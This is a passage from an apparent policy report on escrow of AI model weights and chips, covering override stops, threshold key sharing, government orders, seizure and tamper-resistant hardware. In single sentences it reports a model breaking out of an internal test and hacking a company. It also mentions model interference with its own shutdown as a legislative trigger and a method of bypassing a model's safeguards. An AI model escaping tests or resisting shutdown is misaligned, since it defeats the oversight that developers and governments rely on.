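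However, a depositor can nearly always find evidence of danger. A model that helps defenders find security flaws also helps attackers, so a depositor could honestly report some risk on any release date. The depositor also has most of the evidence and can choose when to look for more.

A stop is more tempting than openly breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of two rivals who have agreed not to race for powerful AI. W is the value of winning such a race compared with keeping the agreement, C is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and F is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Breaking it pays only if

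W(1 − C)F > 1.

If W is 1.5 and C is 10%, F has to be above 74%, and few states could be that confident. A depositor that calls a safety stop doesn't restart the race, so even a small advantage may be worth having.

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* studies governments that fix their exchange rates but may change them in times of stress if they accept the political damage. Such a clause can make society better off in principle, but governments with limited credibility find it hard to apply, and the outcome can be far worse than under an irrevocable rate. This is partly because people who expect a devaluation demand higher wages and interest rates, which make devaluing more tempting. Expecting an emergency stop could likewise make one more likely. A beneficiary that expects a stop may secretly train its own models, which would give the depositor a good reason to call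 one if it found out.

An override is most useful when the deposit is recent or when an agreement has halted frontier training everywhere. Stopping the release of an old model protects nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

### What a stop can still undo

A stop on the release of model weights has to come before the beneficiary gets the decryption key. After that, the depositor can refuse to make later deposits but cannot take back the weights already released.

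Permission to use more chips is easier to take back. If the chips depend on updates that expire, the signers can lower the limit at the next update, though the beneficiary keeps any model it has trained in the meantime. If the chips have a ratchet, the signers can only refuse to raise the limit further.

Sealed use lies in between. The beneficiary's chips can stop running a model when their permission for it expires, and the beneficiary has no readable copy unless it has broken into a chip. But if the authorities have signed the model as permanently allowed, the chips keep running it.

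If a release can be reversed, there is less need for a power to stop it beforehand, but the beneficiary could later lose what it received. A depositor that can cut a limit from 8,000 chips to 4,000 can take away computing power that hospitals or ministries already rely on. For chips, a reasonable compromise is an override that can hold the limit at its current level but not lower it.

### Charging for a stop

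In an economic model of central banking, a government makes its promise of low inflation believable by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. The government can still dismiss the banker, but it suffers a loss if it does. The banker ignores political pressure in ordinary times but gives way after an extreme shock, when dismissal would be worth that loss to the government. An override might similarly work without being used. A beneficiary that saw serious evidence, and knew that the depositor was ready to pay for a stop, might agree to stronger safeguards instead.

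In its simplest form, the depositor overrides when the expected harm avoided exceeds the fixed cost:

pH > k.

Here p is the probability that the release would cause serious harm, H is the size of the harm, and k is the cost of calling a stop. But the depositor also gains an advantage A from any delay, so it will really stop the release when

pH + A > k.

If the delay costs everyone else L in lost use, a stop is worthwhile only when pH is greater than L. The depositor will follow that rule if the parties set

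k = A + L,

because A then cancels out.

Suppose H is 100, A is 3 and L is 6. The beneficiary loses as much as the advantage is worth, so the advantage adds nothing to the total. On 80% of release dates there is no sign of danger. On 15% there is a doubtful warning, with a 4% chance of the harm, and on 5% a serious finding, with a 40% chance. The last column of the table gives the average harm avoided per release, minus the loss from delay.

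| Cost of a stop | When the depositor stops a release | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every time | −3.4 |
| 5 | After a doubtful warning or a serious finding | +1.4 |
| 9 | After a serious finding | +1.7 |
| 50 | Never | 0 |

If a stop costs 2, the depositor stops every release, and the parties would be better off with no override. If it costs 50, the depositor does not stop a release even after a serious finding.

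Rosendorff and Milner show what else can go wrong when the cost is high. In their model, a country that gains B from breaking the rules keeps to them if B is less than k. It uses the escape clause if B is at least k and no more than a limit K. If both B and k are above K, it leaves the agreement for good. K is the cost at which paying for the escape and leaving are equally attractive, so

K = δ(V − V₀),

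where V is the future value of the agreement, V₀ is the value of a future without it, and δ is the weight the country gives to the future. If K is 30 in the numerical case, a depositor with a serious finding gains 43 from stopping the release. With k at 50, it would break the agreement if it could. A lock that works prevents this, and the dangerous model then comes out on time.

The right cost of a stop also changes over time. If the beneficiary is catching up and A rises from 3 to 12, a cost of 9 no longer deters the depositor from stopping a release without evidence, and the parties should raise it to 18. They will have to guess the right cost, because only the depositor knows what it gains from a delay.

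Rosendorff and Milner found that cost had the expected effect under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Countries that used its main escape clause owed the affected exporters compensation or faced retaliation. They used it about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Antidumping duties, which served a similar purpose but did not require compensation, were used more than 2,000 times after 1970. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own sales. Negotiators eventually banned such limits and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years, which reduced the penalty for using the official clause. If an escrow's override is expensive, the depositor might likewise prefer a free "technical delay". The escrow agreement should therefore count any late delivery as a stop and charge for it.

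In their model, a country pays the penalty willingly because it wants cooperation to continue, and an international body only has to confirm the payment. This works less well for an escrow. The model's two countries are identical, trade indefinitely, and may each need the clause. In an escrow, only the depositor has something to deliver, and the deliveries end. At the last delivery, V is hardly greater than V₀, so K is close to zero and the depositor has little reason to pay. It should therefore pay in advance by leaving a bond with a third party, who gives it to the beneficiary if a release is stopped.

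The rules could also require the depositor to suspend its own use of the model during a stop. This would deter a depositor that only wants an advantage more than one that believes its model is dangerous to everybody. It is a poorer test of the depositor's motives when the danger comes from what a particular beneficiary might do.

### The American shutdown bill

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill for a domestic override. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying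 an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

An escrow could borrow some features of the bill. The bill requires a proportionate response, and the rules may include milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or returning to an earlier version. The company also has to preserve the weights, so a stop doesn't destroy anything.

The bill's time limits would suit an escrow badly. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the request is pending, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can go to court, but the bill sets no end date for an order and requires no vote to renew it. The model therefore stays off if officials do nothing, whereas in an escrow their inaction should end the stop. The government's only burden in issuing an order is having to report it to Congress.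 A foreign beneficiary would have no say, since the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a model's interference with its own shutdown. Waiting for an incident may be acceptable when a model runs on a company's servers, but a stop would come too late for weights that had already been released.

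The House of Representatives bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Days before the bill was introduced, an OpenAI model broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion would cover that incident.

### Who may call a stop, and for how long

Vague grounds for stopping a release invite frequent stops. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, countries could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not define, and Rosendorff and Milner report that countries often devalued. An escrow's rules should name the tests that justify a stop and allow only findings that are new since the deposit. Otherwise a depositor could seal a model while already holding a finding that would stop its release.

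The depositor will often discover a danger first, so it should be able to stop a release immediately, but only for a short time unless others agree to extend the stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if every party has to sign a restriction, the one that tolerates the most risk decides for all of them. If one signature is enough, the decision falls to the party that gains most from delay. A majority can also abuse its power, for example by threatening to stop releases unless a leading developer shares its technology.

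A stop should expire unless the signers renew it, and each renewal should need more signatures, because evidence of a real danger should convince more people as they study it. American trade law allows temporary protection for up to five years, with a possible three more, but a model would be nearly worthless after such a delay. The terms should also limit the number of stops, or a new one could begin whenever the last one ended.

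Beneficiaries will usually vote against a stop, so giving them a veto from the start would make the override useless. Giving them a vote raises the number of neutral signers the depositor has to persuade. For long renewals of a stop, it makes sense to require the agreement of at least one beneficiary. Beneficiaries may have their own reasons to agree, such as a hidden flaw that would make the model unsafe for them to use.

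Part of the release can often continue. The beneficiary might get sealed use of the model instead of its weights, or an older model that passed the tests. The signers could hold back chips meant for research without interrupting those that run existing services.

### A full specification and its worst case

Consider the group of seven key holders with two from the depositor's side, two beneficiaries and three neutrals. These terms would give it a limited override:

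1. The depositor's two signers can stop a release for 14 days, if they give the others their evidence.
2. Four signatures extend the stop by 60 days.
3. Five signatures extend it by another 60 days.
4. Any longer stop needs six signatures, and so at least one beneficiary.
5. The escrow allows two stops in all, and both can apply to the same release.
6. When a stop ends, the holders have seven days to complete the release.

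With m stops, a first period of a days, extensions of r₁ and r₂ days, and c days to complete the release, the longest delay without a beneficiary's consent is

m(a + r₁ + r₂ + c) = 2 × (14 + 60 + 60 + 7) = 282 days.

A depositor with less support gets less time. The last column assumes that the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year.

| Who supports the stops | Longest delay | Running cost of the sealed model against the going rate, compared with the due date |
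|---|---|---|
| The depositor's side alone | 42 days | 1.3 times |
| The depositor's side and two neutrals | 162 days | 3.1 times |
| The depositor's side and all three neutrals | 282 days | 7.3 times |

In the five-year chip schedule, a stop would hurt the beneficiary most at the last increase, from 8,000 to 16,000 chips. If that increase were delayed by 282 days, the beneficiary would lose about 6,200 chip-years, a fifth of the promised total, unless the parties extended the schedule. The maximum delay is 282 days if the limit of two stops covers the whole escrow. If the limit applied to each of the four increases separately, the signers could call stops lasting a total of 1,128 days.

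If each neutral has a 10% chance of wrongly siding with the depositor, as assumed earlier, an unjustified first extension has a 2.8% chance of passing and an unjustified second one has a 0.1% chance. But if each neutral has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a justified extension, a justified second extension fails 27% of the time. A designer who worries more about dangerous releases than about unjustified delays could require only four signatures for each extension.

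The 282-day limit on the override applies even when the danger is real. Once it expires, the weights are released unless a beneficiary agrees to wait. The override gives the parties time to repair vulnerable software or agree on a safer model, but it cannot cancel the release.

### Where a stop fits in each lock

With a 4-of-7 key, any four holders can block a release by withholding their shares, whatever the agreement says about stops. An official stop only permits holders to wait, and any four who ignore it can still open the file. The key-sharing scheme can't enforce a 14-day or 60-day limit either.

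A second lock could enforce the outer limit on a stop. The depositor would lock one copy of the file key so that four holders can open it from the due date, and lock another copy to a public time network such as drand, for a date 282 days later. The second copy would then open on that date even if the holders refused to end a stop. This is an inference from how the parts work, and the second lock adds the risks that the key could open early or the network could shut down.

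A threshold clock like drand's cannot easily stop a single release, because one signature opens every file locked to the same round. But the same mathematics works for any agreed message, not only a round number, so the depositor could lock the file key to the words "release deposit 7". The nodes would sign those words once the date had passed, unless a stop was in force. They would then be acting as key holders, because they would have to follow the dispute and decide whether the stop was valid. Here too, a second copy locked to a later round could limit how long a stop could delay the release.

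Because a chip's owner can block a stop notice, the guarantee processor's rules have to treat silence as a stop. On the date of an increase, the chip would raise its limit at once if it received a signed all-clear. Without one, it would wait for the maximum delay and then raise the limit anyway. If s of n signers are enough for a stop, the all-clear needs

n − s + 1

signatures. With seven signers, a stop by any four means that an all-clear also takes four, while a stop by five means that it takes three. At the extreme, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making a licence from any one of several major states sufficient, so that disabling a chip takes all of them. In an escrow, that group would have to leave out the beneficiary, which would always sign. A chip also cannot distinguish a signer that objects from one that has lost its key or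 is merely slow, so absent signers count as votes for a stop.

Nobody can add an override to a published time-lock puzzle, because the beneficiary solves it on its own machines and needs nobody's signature. A depositor that wants to be able to stop the release has to arrange this beforehand, for example by hiding only half of the file key in the puzzle and giving the other half to key holders. The beneficiary then loses the puzzle's protection against refusal, because the key holders can withhold their half.

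## Legal orders against key holders, developers and chip makers

A government that finds an emergency override too restrictive can bypass it by ordering people in its territory not to cooperate with a release. Such an order requires no bond or votes from neutral signers, and it may last longer than 282 days. A state depositor also makes the laws that bind its developers, chip makers and key holders, so it can create a legal obstacle and then cite it as the reason for not delivering.

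A government can order a key holder to hand over its share of the key, which helps open the file, or not to use the share, which helps keep the file shut.

### Orders to hand over a share and orders not to use it

In a 4-of-7 scheme, any four holders can open the file and any four (n − t + 1) can block it. The number of governments that must act together to reach four holders depends on where the holders are. The last column assumes that each government has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of silencing all the holders in its territory, independently of the others.

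| Legal systems | Holders in each | Governments needed to reach four holders | Chance that orders block the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 1 | 10% |
| Three | 3, 2 and 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Seven | 1 | 4 | 0.27% |

In a group that includes two holders from the depositor's side, the depositor's government has to reach only two more.

Each order has to reach four holders, but dividing the key protects much better against forced disclosure than against the other order. A government with three shares learns nothing about the key, and it still needs the encrypted file. If the other holders find out, they can renew their shares without the three that gave theirs up. The depositor's government, which has the most reason to interfere, doesn't need the key, because it can get the original model from the developer.

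An order not to use a share is easier to obey, since the holder only has to do nothing. The government doesn't need to know where the share is, and renewing the shares makes no difference. Even an order that reaches too few holders to block a release makes it more likely to fail. If the country with three holders orders them not to use their shares, all four remaining holders have to act. If each of those fails 10% of the time, the chance of a blocked release is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. If the seven holders are in seven different countries, one government's order leaves six, only four of whom have to act, and the chance is 1.6%.

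Any four holders who are free to act can create shares for replacements in other countries, but this becomes impossible once four holders have stopped responding. Raising the threshold to five shares would not help, because the country with three holders could then block the release on its own.

A determined individual might defy an order not to use a share, because publishing it takes a second and the government could only punish the holder afterwards. A bank or a ministry is less likely to risk punishment.

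### Other people a government can order

The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. No such chokepoint exists for a file that the beneficiary already has, but an escrow creates new chokepoints wherever it needs someone's cooperation.

| Order | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The depositor must make no more deposits | Delivery of newer models | Models already in escrow, though they lose value |
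| The firmware signer must stop signing | Chips that need regular updates, once the current one expires | Chips with licences signed in advance or limits with an end date, if they need no updates |
| The chip maker must stop deliveries and repairs | Later chips and spare parts | Chips already delivered |
| The cloud host must close the beneficiary's account | Models on rented machines | Models and files on the beneficiary's own machines |
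| The operators of a time-lock network must not sign | Files locked to that network, if the order reaches enough nodes | Files that a second network or a puzzle can also open |

None of these orders can block a time-lock puzzle once the beneficiary has both the puzzle and the encrypted weights, so the depositor's government would have to act before delivery. The beneficiary also needs chips and code to run the model by the time it solves the puzzle, and orders can still cut off the supply of both.

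In a 23-node time-lock network like drand's, governments would have to silence 11 nodes to block a release, or make 13 sign to open the file early.

A cloud host can promise to resist a legal order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes Microsoft's commitment to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. But the host may have to obey the order until the court decides.

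### The American directive of June 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly the US government could act against a developer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

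The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. As Anthropic understood it, the concern was a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

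Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

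Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

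An 18-day delay would do little harm to an escrow. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a sealed model becomes about 13% more expensive relative to the going rate in that time. The speed of the order is more worrying, because a depositor due to deliver weights to a foreign beneficiary that weekend would have had to break the law to keep its promise.

Many of the legal doubts about the directive would not help the beneficiary of a weight escrow. The Harvard essay questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein considers the weights themselves the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for stopping an escrow from releasing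 weights than it had in June.

A beneficiary may also struggle to find out what the rules are. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it.

### Whether sending a key share abroad is an export

Sending the encrypted weights abroad may require permission, even before anyone sends a key. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending unclassified software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the sender does not intentionally store it in China or certain other countries. The exemption would therefore not cover encrypted weights that a Chinese beneficiary kept from the start.

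The exemption also requires that no third party receive the means of decryption. A depositor could argue that no single key holder has those means, but four of them together do. The rule wasn't written for divided keys, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument.

The rules for keys are stricter. A person who sends "access information", which includes decryption keys, needs permission comparable to that for exporting the software itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this applies if the sender knows that the transfer would lead to an unauthorised release. A complete key clearly qualifies, but the rule doesn't mention shares of a key. Since one share in a 4-of-7 scheme can't decrypt anything on its own, a holder could argue that sending it releases nothing. This argument is weakest for the fourth share, which completes the key. The escrow agreement would also show that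 every holder knew what the shares were for.

Key holders would probably still need permission if each carried out part of the decryption without sending its share. The regulations also require permission for any act that causes a release, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says can be to another person or "to yourself". On a plain reading, even a beneficiary that solved a time-lock puzzle would need American permission to open controlled weights. The United States could not stop the beneficiary from solving the puzzle, though it could punish companies that used the model.

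A depositor should therefore get permission for the weights, the shares and the final release before it distributes anything. The permission should cover the whole term of the escrow, although a later government might revoke it.

US export controls treat a software key that allows somebody to use hardware, or renews that permission, in the same way as the hardware itself. Galbraith and Weinberg (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys*, point out that a renewal can need government permission even if the first key did not, for example because the customer has since been added to the Entity List of restricted foreign parties. If a chip needs a new licence key every week, each renewal may therefore be a separate export. The US government could stop lawfully sold chips from working by putting the buyer on the list and refusing permission for further keys.

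Licences signed in advance and delivered with the chips avoid this problem because nobody has to export them later. Keys that unlock dormant functions are also exempt. A signature that raises the limit on chips already running might be exempt too, but a licence that starts an idle chip probably would not be.

American law may still apply to a developer or chip maker that moves to another country. The regulations cover advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology, wherever the chips are going. They also cover the weights of the most advanced models trained on controlled chips in foreign data centres.

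It is less clear whether the government would enforce the rule on weights. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a January 2025 rule required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat it as rescinded. But the text remains in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury describes the rule as still in effect but unenforced. The firm also warns of a five-year limitation period, so a company that exported weights while the rule was unenforced could face a penalty under a later administration.

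### Sanctions and emergency production

The US Treasury can use sanctions to forbid dealings with a foreign beneficiary, and its sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the underlying law protects "informational materials", and the company that challenged the June directive has argued that these include AI models. The Harvard Law Review essay describes sanctions law as an even weaker basis for such a directive than export law.

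An emergency production order could delay chips without forbidding their export. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies fill defence orders ahead of others. A chip maker that obeyed could deliver an escrow's chips months late, and the Act would protect it from claims for the resulting damages. An escrow that delivers every chip at the start is much less exposed to such delays than one that relies on yearly deliveries.

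### Britain's secret order to Apple

A government can also order a company to change a system so that the government can get the keys, and forbid the company to tell anyone. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had sent Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional service that keeps the keys to users' iCloud backups on their own devices, so that Apple cannot read the backups. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) says that the order covered users worldwide and that companies may not reveal such notices even to the US Congress.

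Apple stopped offering the service to new users in Britain and challenged the order. The government asked for a hearing to be held without the public knowing it was taking place. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), although it acknowledged that courts must usually accept the government's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational or legally flawed.

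American pressure seems to have helped Apple more quickly than the courts did. In August 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand on Apple. But within weeks the British government reportedly issued a new order aimed at British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple's case ended because circumstances had changed, and it began another in July 2026.

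On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes a letter in which two members of Congress say Britain let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, but not Congress.

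Official confirmation came about 22 months after the first notice. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a sealed model delayed for that long would cost about 110 times the going rate to run. A beneficiary that went to court might win access to a model no longer worth using.

A similar order could require the company that supplies the key holders' equipment to secretly keep copies of their key shares, so that the government would never have to contact the holders.

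Apple avoided giving access to new users' protected backups by withdrawing the service, but a key holder has no equally good option. If it erases its share and resigns, nobody can force it to hand over the share. However, this leaves one fewer holder to open the file.

### How well legal protections work

Placing holders in several countries protects them only if those countries are willing to resist pressure. Allies may issue orders together, and a holder may have offices, customers or suppliers in the depositor's country, so the safest holder is one with nothing there or elsewhere that the depositor's government can threaten. Under American export rules, obeying a foreign law does not excuse a breach. A bank with a New York branch might therefore refuse to release its share even if its home country's law required it.

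An international escrow body could have stronger protection if a treaty gave it the same legal status as the United Nations. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, its archives are inviolable wherever they are, and its officials are immune from legal process for their official acts. This status would protect an escrow body well against orders to hand over a key share, and would stop courts from punishing staff who released one. But member states could still pressure the director to waive immunity or to delay, and the immunity would not cover outside suppliers, such as the company that signs the chips' firmware.

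Immunity also depends on the state that grants it. An American law of 1945 gives international organisations immunities but lets the president withdraw them, so an escrow body would need a treaty as well. It would also need a matching exemption from export rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) exempts governments, international organisations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could serve as a model, but the government could later narrow any exemption it created.

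A host-state agreement is a treaty between an international body and the country where it has its offices. The agreement could forbid the host to search those offices, cut the body's communications or stop its staff from using a key share. In 1987, the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the United Nations in New York. A federal court refused to apply the law to the mission because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the US agreement with the United Nations. The ruling implies that a more explicit law could have overridden the agreement.

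The depositor's state could also ratify a treaty that forbids it to interfere with the release. An order against the key holders would then breach international law, and a domestic court might be able to block the order. But American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty if the two conflict, and the British Parliament can repeal any law that puts a treaty into effect. An international court could rule against the state but might have no means of enforcing its judgment. The treaty should at least prevent a state from escaping the duty by withdrawing shortly before a release.

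None of these protections helps much if nobody knows about an order, so the holders should have a way to show that one of them can no longer act. For example, they could open a test file together every month, using the same key shares that open the real file. If a holder stopped taking part, the others would notice and could replace it, even if it could not explain its absence. But a government could get around this by allowing the tests and forbidding only the real release, or by waiting until the release date to issue its order.

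## Physical seizure of weights, chips and keys

Either side of an escrow might use force. A beneficiary tired of waiting could seize the locked chips or sealed models on its territory and try to open them early. A depositor that regrets its promise could seize or destroy the devices that hold the key. A key holder may defy a court order, but it cannot stop soldiers from taking those devices.

| Seizure | What the seizer holds the next day | What it still lacks |
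|---|---|---|
| The beneficiary takes locked chips | The hardware, with whatever running time is left | Further licences, firmware repairs and spare parts |
| The beneficiary takes machines that run a sealed model | Working machines with the model's key inside them | A readable copy, unless it breaks into a chip |
| The beneficiary takes key shares | Some shares, and the encrypted weights it already had | The remaining shares it needs to open the file |
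| The depositor takes key shares | Shares it has no use for, since it has the original model | Nothing, if the other holders can no longer open the file |
| The depositor takes the devices that sign chip licences | The power to refuse new licences | Control over licences it has already handed over |

The beneficiary needs what it seizes to work, while the depositor only needs the release to fail. In the 4-of-7 scheme where each side has two holders and three are neutral, either side has to raid two neutral holders to force or block the release. If a seized device has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of erasing its share before anyone can read it, the beneficiary gets both shares only 25% of the time. The depositor blocks the release whether or not the devices erase their shares.

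### Which chips are worth forcing open

Delivering every chip at the start protects a beneficiary against export bans and late shipments, but also puts all the locked chips within its reach.

In the five-year schedule, 2,000 of the 16,000 chips are open at the start of the second year. Suppose the beneficiary then considers forcing the rest, and wants to use every chip until the end of the fifth year. Each attempt either opens a chip or destroys it. A chip due for release at the start of the third year provides three years of use if the beneficiary waits, or four if the attempt succeeds, so forcing it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. The threshold is 50% for chips due a year later and 25% for the 8,000 due at the start of the fifth year.

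The largest batch is therefore the most tempting target, even with a fairly good lock. These figures leave out retaliation, which makes an attack less attractive, and the ageing of chips, which makes it more attractive. The depositor could store the last batch in a neutral country until it is due, but the beneficiary would then have to trust that country to hand over the chips.

### Defences that destroy what they protect

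A secure enclosure can respond to tampering by erasing a secret, such as a key share, or by disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to disable it, such as a voltage surge from pre-charged capacitors. A battery keeps the tamper sensors working if somebody cuts the power.

Both responses destroy the asset to keep it from whoever seizes it. That is effective against a beneficiary that wants to use the chips early. But a depositor that no longer wants the release could prevent it by setting off the sensors, and might blame the beneficiary for tampering. Whoever sets off the alarm, the beneficiary loses the chips. Replacing all 16,000 at $30,000 each would cost $480 million, so the agreement should include a bond or spare chips held elsewhere.

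The sensors also cannot distinguish a thief from a repair technician. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Petrie and Aarne quote Meta as attributing 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. They suggest sealing spare chips into each enclosure so that nobody has to open it for repairs. However, an attacker who breaks into a larger enclosure gets more chips at once.

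Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they find it hard to estimate the cost of opening each additional device. That cost matters more for chips than for sealed models, because opening a single device may be enough to expose a model.

### How large an attack a chip lock can withstand

Petrie proposes an embedded off-switch to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It is designed mainly to withstand a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. A state that openly attacks chips it holds would be harder to defend against.

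The design relies mainly on the amount of work involved to protect against the secret project. An attacker would have to disable more than 50 million security blocks, which is most of those in 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each. A budget of $1 billion comes to $100,000 a chip, over three times the price of an H100, so the project would do better to buy unlocked chips if it could find any.

A state has more ways to avoid this work, since it may have helped design or manufacture the chips, or may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. It also has no need to hide. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty and then puts thousands of technical experts to work on the locks.

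Inspecting sample chips and mixing several kinds of block make it less likely that a single discovery will unlock everything. But Petrie does not estimate how long the design would resist a state, and reports no tests against either attacker. A depositor that delivers chips to a rival should therefore rely on the off-switch only to delay the rival.

### Copies in several countries

The encrypted weights are easy to protect against seizure by the depositor because every beneficiary can keep a copy. Keys are harder to protect, since backups guard against their destruction but give thieves more places to steal them from.

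Suppose that each copy of a key share has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 10% chance of being stolen. With one copy of each share, a 4-of-7 scheme has a 0.27% chance of losing too many shares to open the file, and the same chance that thieves get enough shares to open it. If every holder keeps a second copy in another country, the chance of losing too many shares falls to about one in three million, but the chance that thieves get enough rises to 2.8%.

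Open seizure is less dangerous in this respect than secret theft, because the holders notice it. As long as at least four of them still have their shares, they can renew them, which makes the stolen ones useless. But renewal also makes every old backup useless, so somebody has to update the copy in each vault. Holders that renew their shares every week would have to open their distant vaults every week, or connect the backups to a network and expose them to hackers. A longer interval, such as three months, would be easier to manage but give thieves more time to collect shares.

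The copies also need to be stored where no single army can seize them all. Two vaults in allied countries may offer little more protection than one.

### The warheads that Ukraine held and Moscow controlled

Ukraine had more than 4,500 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Russia had removed the smaller, tactical ones by May 1992, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), three specialists discuss Mariana Budjeryn's history of these events, and she replies.

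Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow controlled three central stores, but she now accepts that Ukraine ran those too. Yet only the Russian president had the briefcase and code needed to launch the missiles. In an interview with Lawfare, the historian Serhii Plokhii likewise says that Ukraine had physical but not operational control.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes two further kinds of control. Positive control ensures that weapons can be used when the proper authority orders it, and negative control prevents their use without such an order. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least negative control. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, he hoped for a "blocking button", but the head of a Ukrainian missile guidance design company confirmed that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement.

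Instead, Kravchuk shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without the code. Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto, because it depended entirely on the general's loyalty. An escrow's key holders would be in a similar position to the general if their equipment let them act without the approval the agreement required.

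Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to take control differ:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Russian officers, as reported at the time by Time | Six months to a year to break the launch codes |
| Unnamed Western analysts, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) | 12 to 18 months for full operational control |
| SIPRI | Aiming the missiles at new targets was probably impossible without satellite data that Ukraine lacked |
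| Budjeryn | No time given, but Ukraine could not have replaced ageing warheads without building a nuclear fuel industry |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. Breaking a code would not have let Ukraine retarget its missiles, and a missile that worked in 1994 would have needed replacement parts later. The Russian officers also had a reason to make the danger sound urgent. The figures in months are therefore best read as guesses about the locks alone.

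A state that seized AI chips would face similar gaps, because it would still need repairs and replacements after opening the locks. A state that opened a sealed model, by contrast, could copy the weights indefinitely, but it would have to open the model quickly. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a model that cost the going rate to run on the day of the seizure will cost 3.6 times the going rate if it takes six months to open, and 47 times if it takes 18 months.

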